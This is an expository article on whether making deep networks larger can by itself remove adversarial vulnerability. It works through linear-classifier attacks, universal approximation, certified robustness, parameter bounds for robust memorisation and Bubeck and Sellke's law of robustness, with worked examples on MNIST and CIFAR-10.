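# Can Overparameterisation Alone Remove Adversarial Vulnerability from Deep Networks?

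## What adversarial examples are and what it would mean for size alone to remove them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although the correct answer has stayed the same. The input is usually a photograph. A program changes the brightness of each pixel by too little for a person to notice, and an image classifier that had labelled the photograph correctly now mislabels it, often with high confidence. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in neural networks in 2013. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that a single quick calculation could produce such inputs. On MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits, a type of network that misclassified about 1% of the unaltered digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered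 ones, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Networks have grown enormously since then, and one hopeful argument is that growth will remove the vulnerability. A network with enough units can represent almost any function, including a classifier that small changes do not fool, so a big enough network should turn out to be such a classifier. The main difficulty with this argument is that a network able to represent such a classifier will not necessarily become one through training.

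### Measuring robustness

A norm measures how slight a change to an input is. Here the input x is a list of d numbers, such as pixel brightnesses, and δ is the change to it. The l-infinity norm of δ is the largest change to any single number. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation radius, ε, is the largest change an attacker may make, and it means little unless the norm is stated. For example, moving each of 3,072 pixel values by 0.03 is a change of 0.03 in l-infinity and of about 1.7 in l2.

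Neither norm captures exactly what people mean by "looks the same". Bartoldson et al., in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, examined images that had fooled their best model within an l-infinity limit and found that some no longer matched their original labels. They estimate that human accuracy under the same attack would level off near 90%, so a larger network that levelled off there too would have no vulnerability left to remove.

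Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly at every point within the perturbation radius. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains that checking the whole region around an image is in general computationally intractable. Researchers therefore run an attack, which searches for a permitted change that causes an error. If the attack finds one, the input is not robust, but a failed attack may have missed an adversarial example. The reported figure is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a stronger attack lowers it towards the true value.

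An upper bound on the error under attack requires certificates, which are proofs that no change within the radius alters the network's answer. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) used adversarial examples to find a lower bound on this error and certificates to find an upper bound, for networks on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

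An attack that works well on a small network can work badly on a large one, which will then look robust. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) describes the earlier findings on very large networks as contradictory, and as unreliable because nobody had checked that the attacks worked. In its own experiments, which include such checks, the larger networks were more robust.

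### A linear classifier under attack

The simplest model that shows the effect has no hidden layers at all. A linear classifier gives each pixel a weight, adds up the weighted pixels into a score w·x, and answers "class A" if the score is positive and "class B" if it is negative. Changing x to x + δ changes the score by w·δ. Suppose the attacker wants to lower the score and may move each pixel by at most ε. Each pixel contributes separately to the sum, so the best attack moves every pixel by the full ε, downwards where the weight is positive and upwards where it is negative. The score then falls by

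ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|),

that is, by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the average absolute weight is m, the fall is εmd. It grows with the number of pixels, while the change to any one pixel stays at ε.

Take a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, the CIFAR-10 format, so that d = 3,072. Scale the values to run from 0 to 1 and let every weight be either +0.03 or −0.03. The absolute weights add up to 92.16. Suppose the score is +2, which a logistic model converts into 88% confidence in class A. The attacker needs ε = 2/92.16, or about 0.022, to bring the score to zero, and that is less than six of the 255 steps in which an ordinary image file records brightness. With eight steps the score falls by 2.89, to −0.89, and the model now gives class B a probability of 71%. (This ignores pixels that are already fully dark or fully bright and cannot move further.)

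Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If each pixel moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift in the score is about 0.05. The chosen direction shifts the score √3,072, or about 55, times as far as a random one. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on randomly perturbed digits as a control, the networks still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of adversarial digits, depending on the kind of noise.

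The same calculation works in l2, where the shortest change that reaches the classifier's boundary has length |w·x| / ‖w‖₂. Here ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the weight vector. In the example the change has length 1.2, while a uniformly mid-grey image has length about 28. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, also requires the true boundary between the classes to be farther from x than the classifier's boundary, so that the changed image is an adversarial example and not just a picture of something else.

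The damage in this example comes from d, the number of inputs, which doesn't change when the network is enlarged. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks fail for much the same reason as linear ones, since engineers choose components that are almost linear because they are easy to train. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, applies the linear method to a deep network. It computes how the model's loss (its measure of error) responds to each pixel, then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss.

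### Size, smoothness and training

A neural network stacks many such linear scores. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of the layer's inputs, adds an offset, and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights and offsets are the network's p trainable parameters. Width is the number of units in a layer, and depth is the number of layers. Doubling the width of two adjacent hidden layers quadruples the number of weights between them, whereas doubling the depth at constant width roughly doubles the total number of parameters.

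A network is overparameterised when p, its number of parameters, exceeds n, the number of training examples. Even a modest network with 3,072 inputs, a single hidden layer of 1,000 units and ten outputs has 3,083,010 parameters, or about 62 for each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. Overparameterised networks can interpolate, meaning they fit the training data perfectly, or more closely than the noise in the labels warrants. Borji (2022), in *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks*, recalls that deep networks can fit even randomly assigned labels without error.

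Many functions can fit the same training points yet behave very differently between them. One measure of the difference is the Lipschitz constant, K, the most a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. For the linear classifier above, with changes measured in l-infinity, K is the sum of the absolute weights, 92.16. If the score at x is larger than Kε in absolute value, no change within radius ε can flip its sign, which certifies that the classifier is robust at x within that radius. K matters only relative to the score, since dividing every weight by ten divides both by ten and leaves the classifier exactly as vulnerable as before.

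For a nonlinear network, a large K is weaker evidence, because the function may be steep only where there are no images. When asked whether the maximum gradient is the correct notion of adversarial robustness, Bubeck (2021), a mathematician then at Microsoft Research, said it is not, but called it "a natural and tractable mathematical proxy".

Ordinary training fits clean data by gradient descent, adjusting the parameters in small steps that reduce the average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training replaces each example with the worst version of it within the radius:

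minimise over parameters: average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y) ],

where y is the correct label. For a linear model with logistic loss the inner maximum has an exact solution. Ordinary training rewards a large margin, meaning a score far on the correct side of zero, and adversarial training rewards the margin minus ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The quantity that made the classifier vulnerable thus appears in the adversarial objective and is missing from the ordinary one. Deep networks have no such formula, and trainers approximate the maximum by running an attack at each step. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples and AI alignment, describes the standard choice, projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps that raise the loss and pulls the result back inside the radius after each one.

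### "Alone", and three claims that are easy to run together

A comparison isolates the effect of size when width or depth grows while the training data, loss and training procedure stay fixed. Few comparisons do this. In their adversarial training experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues widened the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer and also changed the objective. Its error on adversarial digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but because both changed, we cannot attribute the fall to width. Comparisons between published models are usually even less controlled, because the larger model tends to be newer and trained on more data with a different procedure.

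The hopeful argument draws on three separate claims:

1. Existence: some large network classifies correctly at every point within the perturbation radius.
2. Necessity: no small network does so, or none that also fits the training data.
3. Training: ordinary training of a large network produces a robust one.

The argument needs existence and training. It does not need necessity, which gives it only limited support. If robustness requires a very large network, then the failure of every small network so far is not evidence for or against large ones, because a network may have enough parameters to be robust and still learn a fragile function.

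Goodfellow and colleagues drew this distinction in 2014, writing that deep networks can at least represent functions that resist adversarial changes, while shallow linear models cannot. They added that the theorem behind this claim does not establish whether a training algorithm will find such a function, and that ordinary training does not require one.

The best-known support for the necessity claim is the law of robustness. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, by Bubeck and Sellke, proves that fitting noisy data smoothly takes about d times as many parameters as merely fitting it. In his public summary, Bubeck presented size only as a necessary condition, predicting that ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, would require at least 100 billion parameters "to possibly attain good robust guarantees". Some readers have nonetheless taken the theory to mean that enough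 scaling will be sufficient. Others reply that large networks still do badly under attack unless they are trained adversarially, and that the failure of defences on small models is no evidence about whether size alone makes large ones robust.

### Who has held the hope, and who has doubted it

FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, wrote in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that the safety community "has often assumed" that robustness would come naturally as systems grew more capable and general. Its researchers doubted this. They had trained an opponent against KataGo, a superhuman Go program, using less than 14% of the computation that went into KataGo, and the opponent won 97% of its games. KataGo's network is small compared with a language model, so the result is stronger evidence against the idea that skill brings robustness than against the idea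 that size does. FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that adversarial robustness would be solved before transformative AI, a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it would never be solved. These estimates cover every possible method, and FAR.AI counted the problem as solved if nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) makes a much more confident claim, that "increased parameter count provides a fundamental defensive advantage against adversarial attacks". In its fitted line, the attack success rate falls by 13.4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Taken literally, the line reaches zero at about 35 billion parameters. But that rate is averaged over random perturbations, masks, corrupted pictures and similar tests, and the linear example shows how much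 less damaging random changes can be than the worst ones. The models also differ in architecture and training method, so the trend does not isolate the effect of size, even on these milder tests.

Borji argues more cautiously that overparameterisation is critical for robust perception but "may not be enough to achieve full robustness", and he expects better architectures to be necessary. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found no steady benefit from size across three sizes of a reward model (a model that scores other models' answers), and one attack succeeded more often as size increased.

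In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk on FAR.AI's experiments, Gleave (2024) suggested that more computation and data might solve adversarial robustness, as they had solved some other problems that had resisted more than a decade of research. However, he reported that without adversarial training, the benefit of larger language models was weak and varied with the dataset.

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* reproduces an older exchange in which even the more optimistic forecast relied on adversarial training as well as size. In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, predicted that gradient descent would go on producing functions with "weird squiggles", odd inputs on which the learned function breaks. "You cannot iron out the squiggles just by using more computing power", he wrote, at least in amounts that the universe could supply. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed.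 He guessed that the smallest network that handles every perturbation correctly is larger than the smallest one that handles most of them, and that adversarial training would probably work with enough capacity and data.

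## Why a large enough network can represent a robust classifier

The existence of a robust network is the one claim behind the hopeful argument that mathematicians have settled. They start from the universal approximation theorem, early versions of which Cybenko and Hornik's group published in 1989. The theorem says that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and any tolerance, however small, some network with a single hidden layer stays within that tolerance of the function at every point of the region, provided that the layer can have as many units as it needs. Almost any nonlinear activation function works. *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2021) quotes a version of the theorem that excludes only polynomials.

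Goodfellow and colleagues based their contrast between deep networks and linear models on this theorem. A linear score w·x stays constant around a training point only if every weight is zero, which makes it constant everywhere, but a network with a hidden layer does not have this restriction.

### The target has to be robust

A network that closely approximates a target function is about as robust as the target, however large the network is. Let g be a target whose sign gives the class, and suppose that g has the correct sign and magnitude at least m at every point within ε of an image. A network whose output differs from g by less than m at all of these points also has the correct sign there, so it is robust at that image. But if g has the wrong sign and magnitude m at some point within ε, a network this close to g is wrong at that point too.

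The existence claim therefore needs a robust target, and one is available whenever the classes keep their distance. Call the two classes A and B, and let every point of A lie at least 2s from every point of B. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, use the function

g(x) = [dist(x, B) − dist(x, A)] / [dist(x, A) + dist(x, B)].

The function g equals +1 on A and −1 on B, and its Lipschitz constant is at most 1/s. If an attacker moves a point of A by ε, the new point is at most ε from A and at least 2s − ε from B, so g is still at least 1 − ε/s. If ε = s/2, any network that differs from g by less than 0.5 everywhere is robust at every point of both classes. Yang and colleagues made a similar observation in 2020. They also found that the classes in real data sets tend to be well separated, often by much more than the perturbation radius,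 which suggests that robust targets exist for real problems too.

### A classifier built from bumps

Bubeck and Sellke give a construction so explicit that one can count its parameters. Let the n training inputs all lie at least distance 1 apart, and let the labels yᵢ be +1 or −1. Put a bump on each input and add them up:

f(x) = y₁ b(‖x − x₁‖) + … + yₙ b(‖x − xₙ‖).

The bump b(r) = max(0, 1 − 2r) is 1 at its centre and falls to zero at distance 1/2. Bubeck and Sellke let it reach zero at distance 1, but the shorter distance keeps the bumps from overlapping and makes the arithmetic easier. Each bump needs d numbers for its centre and one for its label, so n bumps need n(d + 1) parameters. The steepest slope is 2 for any n and d.

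For example, suppose the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) in the plane have labels +1, −1 and +1. No linear classifier fits these labels, because a linear score changes sign at most once along a line. The bump function fits them with nine parameters. If an attacker moves the first point to (0.3, 0.3), a distance of 0.42, its own bump contributes 0.15 and the other two contribute nothing, so f = 0.15 and the class is still correct. Moving the middle point to (1.2, 0.4), a distance of 0.45, gives f = −0.11, which is also correct. No move shorter than 1/2 changes the sign. No classifier can guarantee correct labels for longer moves, since (0.5, 0) lies exactly 1/2 from two points with opposite labels.

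Only differently labelled points need to be at least 1 apart, because one can take the largest bump within each class instead of the sum without changing the slope or the parameter count. For random points on a high-dimensional sphere, all pairs are at least 1 apart with near certainty, as long as n grows no faster than a power of d. For a data set the size of MNIST, with 60,000 images of 784 pixels, n(d + 1) is 47 million, and for CIFAR-10 it is 154 million, both ordinary sizes for a modern network.

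The construction can also use fewer parameters, but the resulting function is steeper. Projecting the inputs onto p/n dimensions before placing the bumps reduces the parameter count to about p. The Lipschitz constant then grows like √(nd/p), so using a quarter of the parameters doubles it. Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness gives the matching lower bound on the Lipschitz constant.

As a classifier, though, the bump function is little more than a lookup table. For example, f is exactly zero at (0, 0.6), so it assigns no class there, even though (0, 0.6) is closest to the first point. Its units also compute distances, whereas standard units compute weighted sums, so a standard network would need extra units to emulate them.

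### Robust networks that come with a proof

A robust network is of limited use to someone who cannot verify that it is robust. Interval bound propagation is a way to attempt this verification with little computation. It starts from the lowest and highest values each pixel can take under attack, then computes for each unit in turn a range that is certain to contain the unit's value. The ranges are often too wide because the method does not account for how quantities depend on each other. For example, if x is between 0 and 1, the method gives x − x a range of −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0.

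Two networks can therefore compute the same function even though the method can certify only one of them. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, give a small example with true outputs from 0 to 1. The method returns exactly that range for one network, but returns 0 to 1.5 for another that computes the same function. So the classical theorem does not settle whether accurate networks with useful interval bounds exist.

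Baader and colleagues proved that for every continuous function there is a network of ReLU units (units that replace negative numbers with zero) whose interval bounds, on every box of inputs, are as close as desired to the function's true minimum and maximum. The proof cuts the function into thin horizontal slices and builds each slice from local bumps on a fine grid, clipping their total so that it never exceeds the height of the slice. At most four slices can then add error to the bounds, and making the slices thinner reduces that error.

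At the time, the best certified accuracy of this kind on CIFAR-10 was 32.04%, at an l-infinity radius of 8/255. The network that achieved it classified only 49.49% of clean images correctly, while ordinary networks exceeded 95%. Baader and colleagues concluded that when training fails to find a network as accurate as an existing one and as easy to certify as the theorem allows, either the network is too small or the optimiser has failed. That is a fair reading, but they gave no bound on how large the network must be, and a grid with just two positions for each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 pixel values already has 2³⁰⁷² points.

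Capping the Lipschitz constant K is another way to certify robustness. If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, neither can the whole network, so K is at most 1 and the size of the score directly gives a safe radius. Multiplying the distance-based target g by s brings it within this cap without changing its sign anywhere. The remaining question is whether networks that obey the cap in every layer can approximate all functions with K at most 1.

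Plain ReLU networks cannot represent some functions with Lipschitz constant 1, such as |x|, if every layer's l2 norm is capped at 1. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) proved in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* that such a network must be linear if its slope has magnitude 1 almost everywhere. A ReLU unit passes on the slope only when its input is positive, so a network that keeps the full slope cannot use its nonlinearity. Without the cap, a ReLU network can represent |x| as max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0), but each of its two layers then has norm √2. Multiplying these norms gives an upper bound of 2 on the Lipschitz constant K, although its true value is 1.

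Anil and colleagues replaced ReLU with GroupSort, which sorts the values within small groups of units. Sorting rearranges numbers without shrinking them, so it preserves the slope. GroupSort can also compute the maximum and minimum of any two networks' outputs, and combinations of these can approximate every function with K at most 1. Their proof limits the sum of absolute weights entering each unit after the first layer, and they left open whether an l2 limit would also work.

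Their experiments suggest that adding layers does little to make up for a poorly chosen activation function. They trained capped networks to fit a cone-shaped function of 512 inputs, on a measure where a perfect fit scores 1. ReLU networks scored 0.46 with three layers and 0.49 with seven, whereas networks that sorted all the values in each layer scored 1.00 with three.

ReLU units turn out to be adequate in a different arrangement. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, studied residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its own input. Their layers compute

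x − τWᵀ max(Wx + b, 0),

where W is a weight matrix and Wᵀ its transpose. Such a layer never stretches distances if τ is at most 2 divided by the squared norm of W. With one input, W = 1, b = 0 and τ = 2, it computes x − 2 max(x, 0), which is −|x|, so the absolute value is back within reach. Murari and colleagues proved that these networks can approximate every single-output function with K at most 1 in the Euclidean norm. With suitable linear maps between the layers, the result holds at a fixed width, and depth alone supplies the capacity.

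### How many parameters robust memorisation takes

For standard ReLU networks, the parameter counts come from research on robust memorisation. A network robustly memorises a training set if it gives the correct label everywhere within ε of each example. The difficulty depends on the ratio ρ = ε/s, where 2s is now the smallest distance between two differently labelled examples. At ρ = 1, the regions around the closest such pair touch, and no continuous function can label both regions correctly.

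A network that doesn't have to be robust needs only about √n parameters to memorise any n distinct examples, and in general no smaller order of size is enough. For 50,000 examples, √n is about 224. Arbitrary binary labels for those examples contain 50,000 bits, so each parameter has to store more than 200 bits on average, and one would expect a network packed this tightly to be fragile.

*The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) proves the tightest bounds with robustness to l2 perturbations, and covers the whole range of ρ. The table shows how many parameters are enough, leaving out constants, logarithms and the weights on the inputs. The right-hand column applies the ranges to a data set with CIFAR-10's dimensions.

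| Range of ρ | Sufficient parameters | Range for n = 50,000 and d = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1/(5n√d) | √n | up to 0.00000007 |
| from there to 1/(5√d) | n d^(1/4) ρ^(1/2) | up to 0.0036 |
| from there to 1 | n d² ρ⁴ | up to 1 |

A robust classifier therefore needs no extra parameters when the radius is very small, but the number needed rises steeply at larger radii. The last formula gives 47 million parameters at ρ = 0.1 and 29 billion at ρ = 0.5, because a radius five times as large requires 625 times as many parameters.

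For ReLU networks, the middle row describes resistance to random noise more than adversarial robustness. Kim and colleagues allow the network to be wrong on an arbitrarily small fraction of the region around each example, measured by drawing points at random. An attacker could instead search for the thin bands where the network fails. Kim and colleagues also show that adding units with a discontinuous activation function removes this error.

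For ρ below 1/2, Li and colleagues had earlier given a much lower figure, of order nd, or about 154 million for the same data. Much of the difference arises because Li and colleagues count only nonzero weights, while Kim and colleagues count every entry in the weight matrices, including zeros.

Kim and colleagues proved that, for some data sets with n > d, a network needs at least ρ²d units in its first hidden layer to classify robustly. One such data set has an example at the origin and d examples with the opposite label, one at distance 1 along each axis. A first layer with m units computes only m weighted sums of the input. If m < d, the input can move in some directions without changing any of those sums. From the origin, these directions span a flat space that passes within √(m/d) of at least one of the axis points. An attacker who can shift both that point and the origin by ε can cover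 a combined distance of 2ε, which here equals ρ. If ρ > √(m/d), the attacker can move the two points to positions where the first layer computes the same sums for both, so the network must give them the same label. Avoiding this requires m ≥ ρ²d.

With ρ = 0.5 and 3,072 inputs, the first layer needs at least 768 units and 2.4 million weights. The worst data set requires somewhere between 2.4 million weights and the upper bound of 29 billion, and nobody has closed the gap.

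Depth can replace some of the width. Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir (2025), in *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization*, proved that width d + 6 is enough for every feasible radius if the network can be very deep, with the number of layers growing with nd. Narrower networks can be robust only at a smaller radius as the data grow. At fixed width k, the guaranteed radius shrinks like n^(−2/k), and to keep it constant the width must grow with the logarithm of n. The networks that memorise with √n parameters can have a constant width of 12, so they cannot be optimally robust when n is very large. The constant in the theorem is so large that at width 12 it excludes nothing until n passes about 10²².

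### New data can cost exponentially more

The memorisation results concern only the training examples. The hopeful argument is about robust accuracy on new images, and Li and colleagues found that this requires a far larger network. They were trying to explain why adversarial training can bring robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images to nearly 100% while robust accuracy on test images stays much lower.

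Their main theorem uses a classification problem that looks easy. The points start on a grid that spans every coordinate except the last, with K positions per axis and spacing of at least 2s. The last coordinate of every grid point is 1/2. A coin toss for each point decides whether it moves a tiny distance up or down along the last axis. Points above 1/2 belong to class A and points below to class B. A linear classifier that uses only the last coordinate makes no mistakes, and a fast algorithm can learn a nearly perfect one from a number of examples proportional to d.

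An attacker, however, can undo the tiny move and return a point's last coordinate to exactly 1/2. A robust network must give the correct class there too, where the last coordinate carries no information, so it has to encode the results of all K^(d−1) coin tosses using only the other coordinates. The VC dimension of a family of functions is the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way, and for ReLU networks it grows only polynomially with the number of parameters. The number of parameters must therefore grow exponentially with d. This remains true if the network is allowed a small constant share of errors. It also remains true for a small perturbation radius, because the initial moves can be made smaller still. With a separation of 0.5, the bound is of order 2^((d−1)/6), or about 10³⁹ for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit.

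Li and colleagues conjecture that this lack of expressive power, rather than weak training algorithms, causes the drop in robust accuracy on test images. The theorem gives that conjecture only modest support. It shows that some pairs of classes are this hard, but the hard pairs have essentially random labels, and natural categories are more orderly. Bartoldson et al. estimate that people would keep close to 90% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images, which is some evidence that photographs are not a worst case.

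Real images also tend to vary in far fewer independent directions than they have pixels. The number of these directions is the intrinsic dimension, k. It is around 10 for handwritten digits, since a few quantities such as slant and stroke thickness describe most of the variation. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke cite one estimate of about 40. Li and colleagues proved that if the data lie on a sufficiently regular k-dimensional surface, a network whose size is exponential in roughly k, instead of d, can classify them robustly. They also proved that exponential growth in k is unavoidable in the worst case.

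This result helps less than it seems to, because the exponent in its upper bound contains an extra factor of log d. For MNIST, the formula still gives more than 10⁹⁰ parameters with its hidden constants set to 1. The result also assumes that the attacker stays on the surface, so every altered digit must itself be a natural-looking digit. Attacks such as the fast gradient sign method are not restricted in this way.

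### When the network stays fixed and the data grow

Bastounis and colleagues proved that, for certain classification problems, every network with a given number of layers and units is either inaccurate or unstable, even though an accurate and stable network of another size exists. The theorem covers every network of the chosen size, so changing the training method does not help, and they explicitly include adversarial training.

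In the inputs used for the proof, the first coordinate takes values such as 1/1.5, 1/2.5 and 1/3.5, which approach zero, and the label alternates from each value to the next. The second coordinate is 0 for one label and a tiny number δ for the other. A network can classify every example correctly by dividing the second coordinate by δ, but an attacker can then change its output by changing that coordinate by δ.

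A stable network has to use the first coordinate, but its size limits how many times its output can change slope along that coordinate. Along a line, a layer of N ReLU units divides the input into at most N + 1 intervals on which the layer is linear. A whole network therefore has at most as many linear pieces as the product of (width + 1) over its hidden layers. If the labels alternate many more times than that, the network must misclassify some points.

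The assumptions limit how much this implies about real networks. The number of examples has to exceed a constant times that product raised to the power 3/2. If the constant is 1, this means about 32,000 examples for one hidden layer of 1,000 units, but about 32 trillion for three such layers. Deep, overparameterised networks are far from meeting this condition. The theorem rules out keeping the network fixed while the data grow without limit, which is not an argument against large networks. Bastounis and colleagues stress that the dimensions of a stable network must change with the data.

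The theorem also doesn't guarantee many failures. With eight times as much data, the guaranteed number of unstable examples rises only fourfold, so their guaranteed share halves, and it tends to zero as the data grows. A network could therefore satisfy the theorem and still be robust almost everywhere. The stable alternative is guaranteed to be stable only within a tiny radius, which shrinks with the fourth power of the number of examples. With the constants again set to 1, that radius is about 10⁻¹² for 1,000 examples, compared with about 0.004 for one brightness step in an image file.

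Bastounis and colleagues also prove that, for some training sets, a network that fits the data exists, but no algorithm, even a randomised one, can compute its outputs on those data with a probability better than 1/2. The algorithm can read each input to any finite number of digits, so it cannot always determine whether a number such as δ is tiny or exactly zero. This obstacle does not arise in this form for digital images, because they have a finite number of brightness levels, which a computer reads exactly. A more ordinary reason why trained networks fall short of the robust ones that exist is that gradient descent on clean data can converge to a fragile solution.

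## Why fitting data smoothly requires many parameters

The parameter counts for robust memorisation are for standard ReLU networks and worst-case data sets. Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness covers typical noisy data and almost any model with adjustable parameters.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Suppose that the n training inputs are independent draws from one distribution in d dimensions, and that each label y is a number between −1 and 1. The noise level, σ², is the average variance of the label once the input is known. No predictor can have a lower mean squared error than σ² on new data, so a model that gets below σ² on the training data has fitted some of the noise. Let η be the amount by which it gets below. The law of robustness is then

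if the average of (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² is at most σ² − η, then K ≥ C × (η/σ) × √(nd/p).

Here K is the Lipschitz constant of f in l2, and C stands for constants and logarithms. With high probability over the draw of the data, the bound holds for every function in the model class at once, so it applies regardless of the training method.

The theorem requires label noise, meaning that σ² is above zero. Without noise, the bound can fail. For example, if every label were +1, a constant function with one parameter would fit perfectly with K = 0. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) cites an estimate that about 3.3% of labels in the most-cited data sets are wrong. If 3.3% of +1 and −1 labels flip at random, σ² is 4 × 0.033 × 0.967, or about 0.13. A model that fits all the labels exactly has η = σ², so the factor η/σ is about 0.36.

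The theorem also requires a Lipschitz parametrisation with bounded weights. A small change to the parameters must change the output by at most a proportionate amount, and no parameter can be larger than some polynomial in n and d. Neural networks with ordinary weights meet these conditions. A weight that a convolutional network uses at many positions counts as one parameter.

The remaining assumption, isoperimetry, concerns the inputs. A distribution satisfies it with constant c if, for every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant K and every t,

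probability that |f(x) − average of f| ≥ t is at most 2 exp(−dt² / (2cK²)).

In high dimensions, isoperimetry makes every smooth function nearly constant on almost all inputs. For example, if points are spread evenly over the unit sphere in 3,072 dimensions, the first coordinate is a function with K = 1. It ranges from −1 to 1, but its typical size is 1/√3,072, or about 0.018. Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a cube also satisfy isoperimetry when suitably scaled. So do points on some curved surfaces, where the dimension of the surface replaces d.

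Photographs as a whole probably do not satisfy isoperimetry with a small c. Overall brightness is a very smooth function of the pixels, yet it differs widely between a beach and a night scene. Bubeck and Sellke therefore allow a mixture of isoperimetric distributions, each of which could represent a cluster of similar images.

### How the proof works

The proof starts with a single function, fixed before the data are drawn, and bounds the probability that it fits labels chosen at random to be +1 or −1 with equal probability. The function's average value is at least 1 away from at least one of the two labels. To fit the data, the function must differ from its average by at least 1 at every point with that label, which is about half the points. With d = 3,072 and c = 1, isoperimetry limits the probability of this at any one point to 2 exp(−1,536/K²). For K = 5 that is about 4 × 10⁻²⁷, and it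 would have to happen at about 25,000 points in a data set of 50,000. For K = 55 the bound is greater than 1, so it doesn't rule out a fit.

Leaving out constants, a fixed function fits all n labels with a probability of at most exp(−nd/K²). A class of N such functions has N chances. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of them succeeds is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities, N exp(−nd/K²). This stays tiny unless log N is at least about nd/K², so a class that contains a fit must have

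K ≥ √(nd / log N), roughly.

The last step is to discretise the class of networks, which is infinite when the weights are real-valued. If each of the p parameters is a 16-bit number, the class has at most 2^(16p) members, so log N is at most about 11p. Substituting this gives √(nd/p), up to a constant factor. For real-valued parameters, Bubeck and Sellke place a fine grid over the space of weights. The Lipschitz parametrisation ensures that each network computes nearly the same function as one on the grid, and the bound on the weights keeps the grid finite. The logarithm of the number of grid points is p times a logarithmic factor.

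The proof needs a slightly different first step for networks that fit only part of the noise. Each label is its average given the input plus a noise term zᵢ. Expanding the squared error shows that a model can get η below the noise level only if its outputs correlate with the noise enough for the average of f(xᵢ)zᵢ to be at least η/4. For a fixed smooth function, isoperimetry makes this average of order K/√(nd). The chance that it reaches η/4 is about exp(−η²nd/K²), again omitting constants, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

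### The bound for CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, so nd is about 154 million. The table leaves out constants, logarithms and the factor η/σ.

| Parameters p | Parameters per example | √(nd/p) |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1 | 55 |
| 36 million | 720 | 2.1 |
| 154 million | 3,072 | 1 |
| 10 billion | 200,000 | 0.12 |

This scale assumes inputs of typical length 1. Two random points of that length are about 1.4 apart, so a function that outputs +1 at one and −1 at the other needs K of at least 1.4, however many parameters it has. Beyond about 77 million parameters, √(nd/p) is below 1.4, so the law gives a weaker lower bound on K than this one.

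The theorem gives only a lower bound on K, so a network with ten billion parameters can have a K far above its bound of 0.12. By setting most of its weights to zero, it can compute any function that a smaller network of the same type can, including the steep ones with K = 55. Adding parameters makes smooth solutions available, such as the sum of bumps that shows the law to be nearly the best possible, but it removes none of the steep ones. Past nd parameters, the theorem therefore allows a smooth fit but does not guarantee one. One kind of model, built on random features, stays fragile at every size.

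The table shows how the bound scales, but the proven constants are much weaker. Bubeck and Sellke's explicit version for finite classes divides the square root by 100, which leaves at most 0.55 when log N equals n. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) divides it by 512 in a version for continuous parameters. At one parameter per example, that constant alone would require more than 262,000 input dimensions for the bound to exceed 1. Bubeck and Sellke's condition on mixtures also fails for CIFAR-10, because 50,000 examples are too few for even two components. So the theorem, taken literally, implies nothing about CIFAR-10, and applying it there assumes that the true constants are close to 1.

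### MNIST, ImageNet and the effective dimension

In a section they call highly speculative, Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with experiments by Madry and colleagues, who had trained networks of several sizes on MNIST to resist attacks. Robust test accuracy jumped from roughly 10% to roughly 90% at about 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at about 3 million.

With all 784 pixels as the dimension, nd is 47 million, well above either size. But Bubeck and Sellke hope the law holds with d replaced by an effective dimension, closer to the intrinsic dimension of the images. They used values between 15 and 150, which put the predicted number of parameters between about 1 and 10 million. This is closer to the experiments than the old rule of one parameter per equation, which they take to predict a number on the order of 10,000. The agreement is weak evidence, though, because the prediction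 spans a tenfold range and the jump to 90% came below it.

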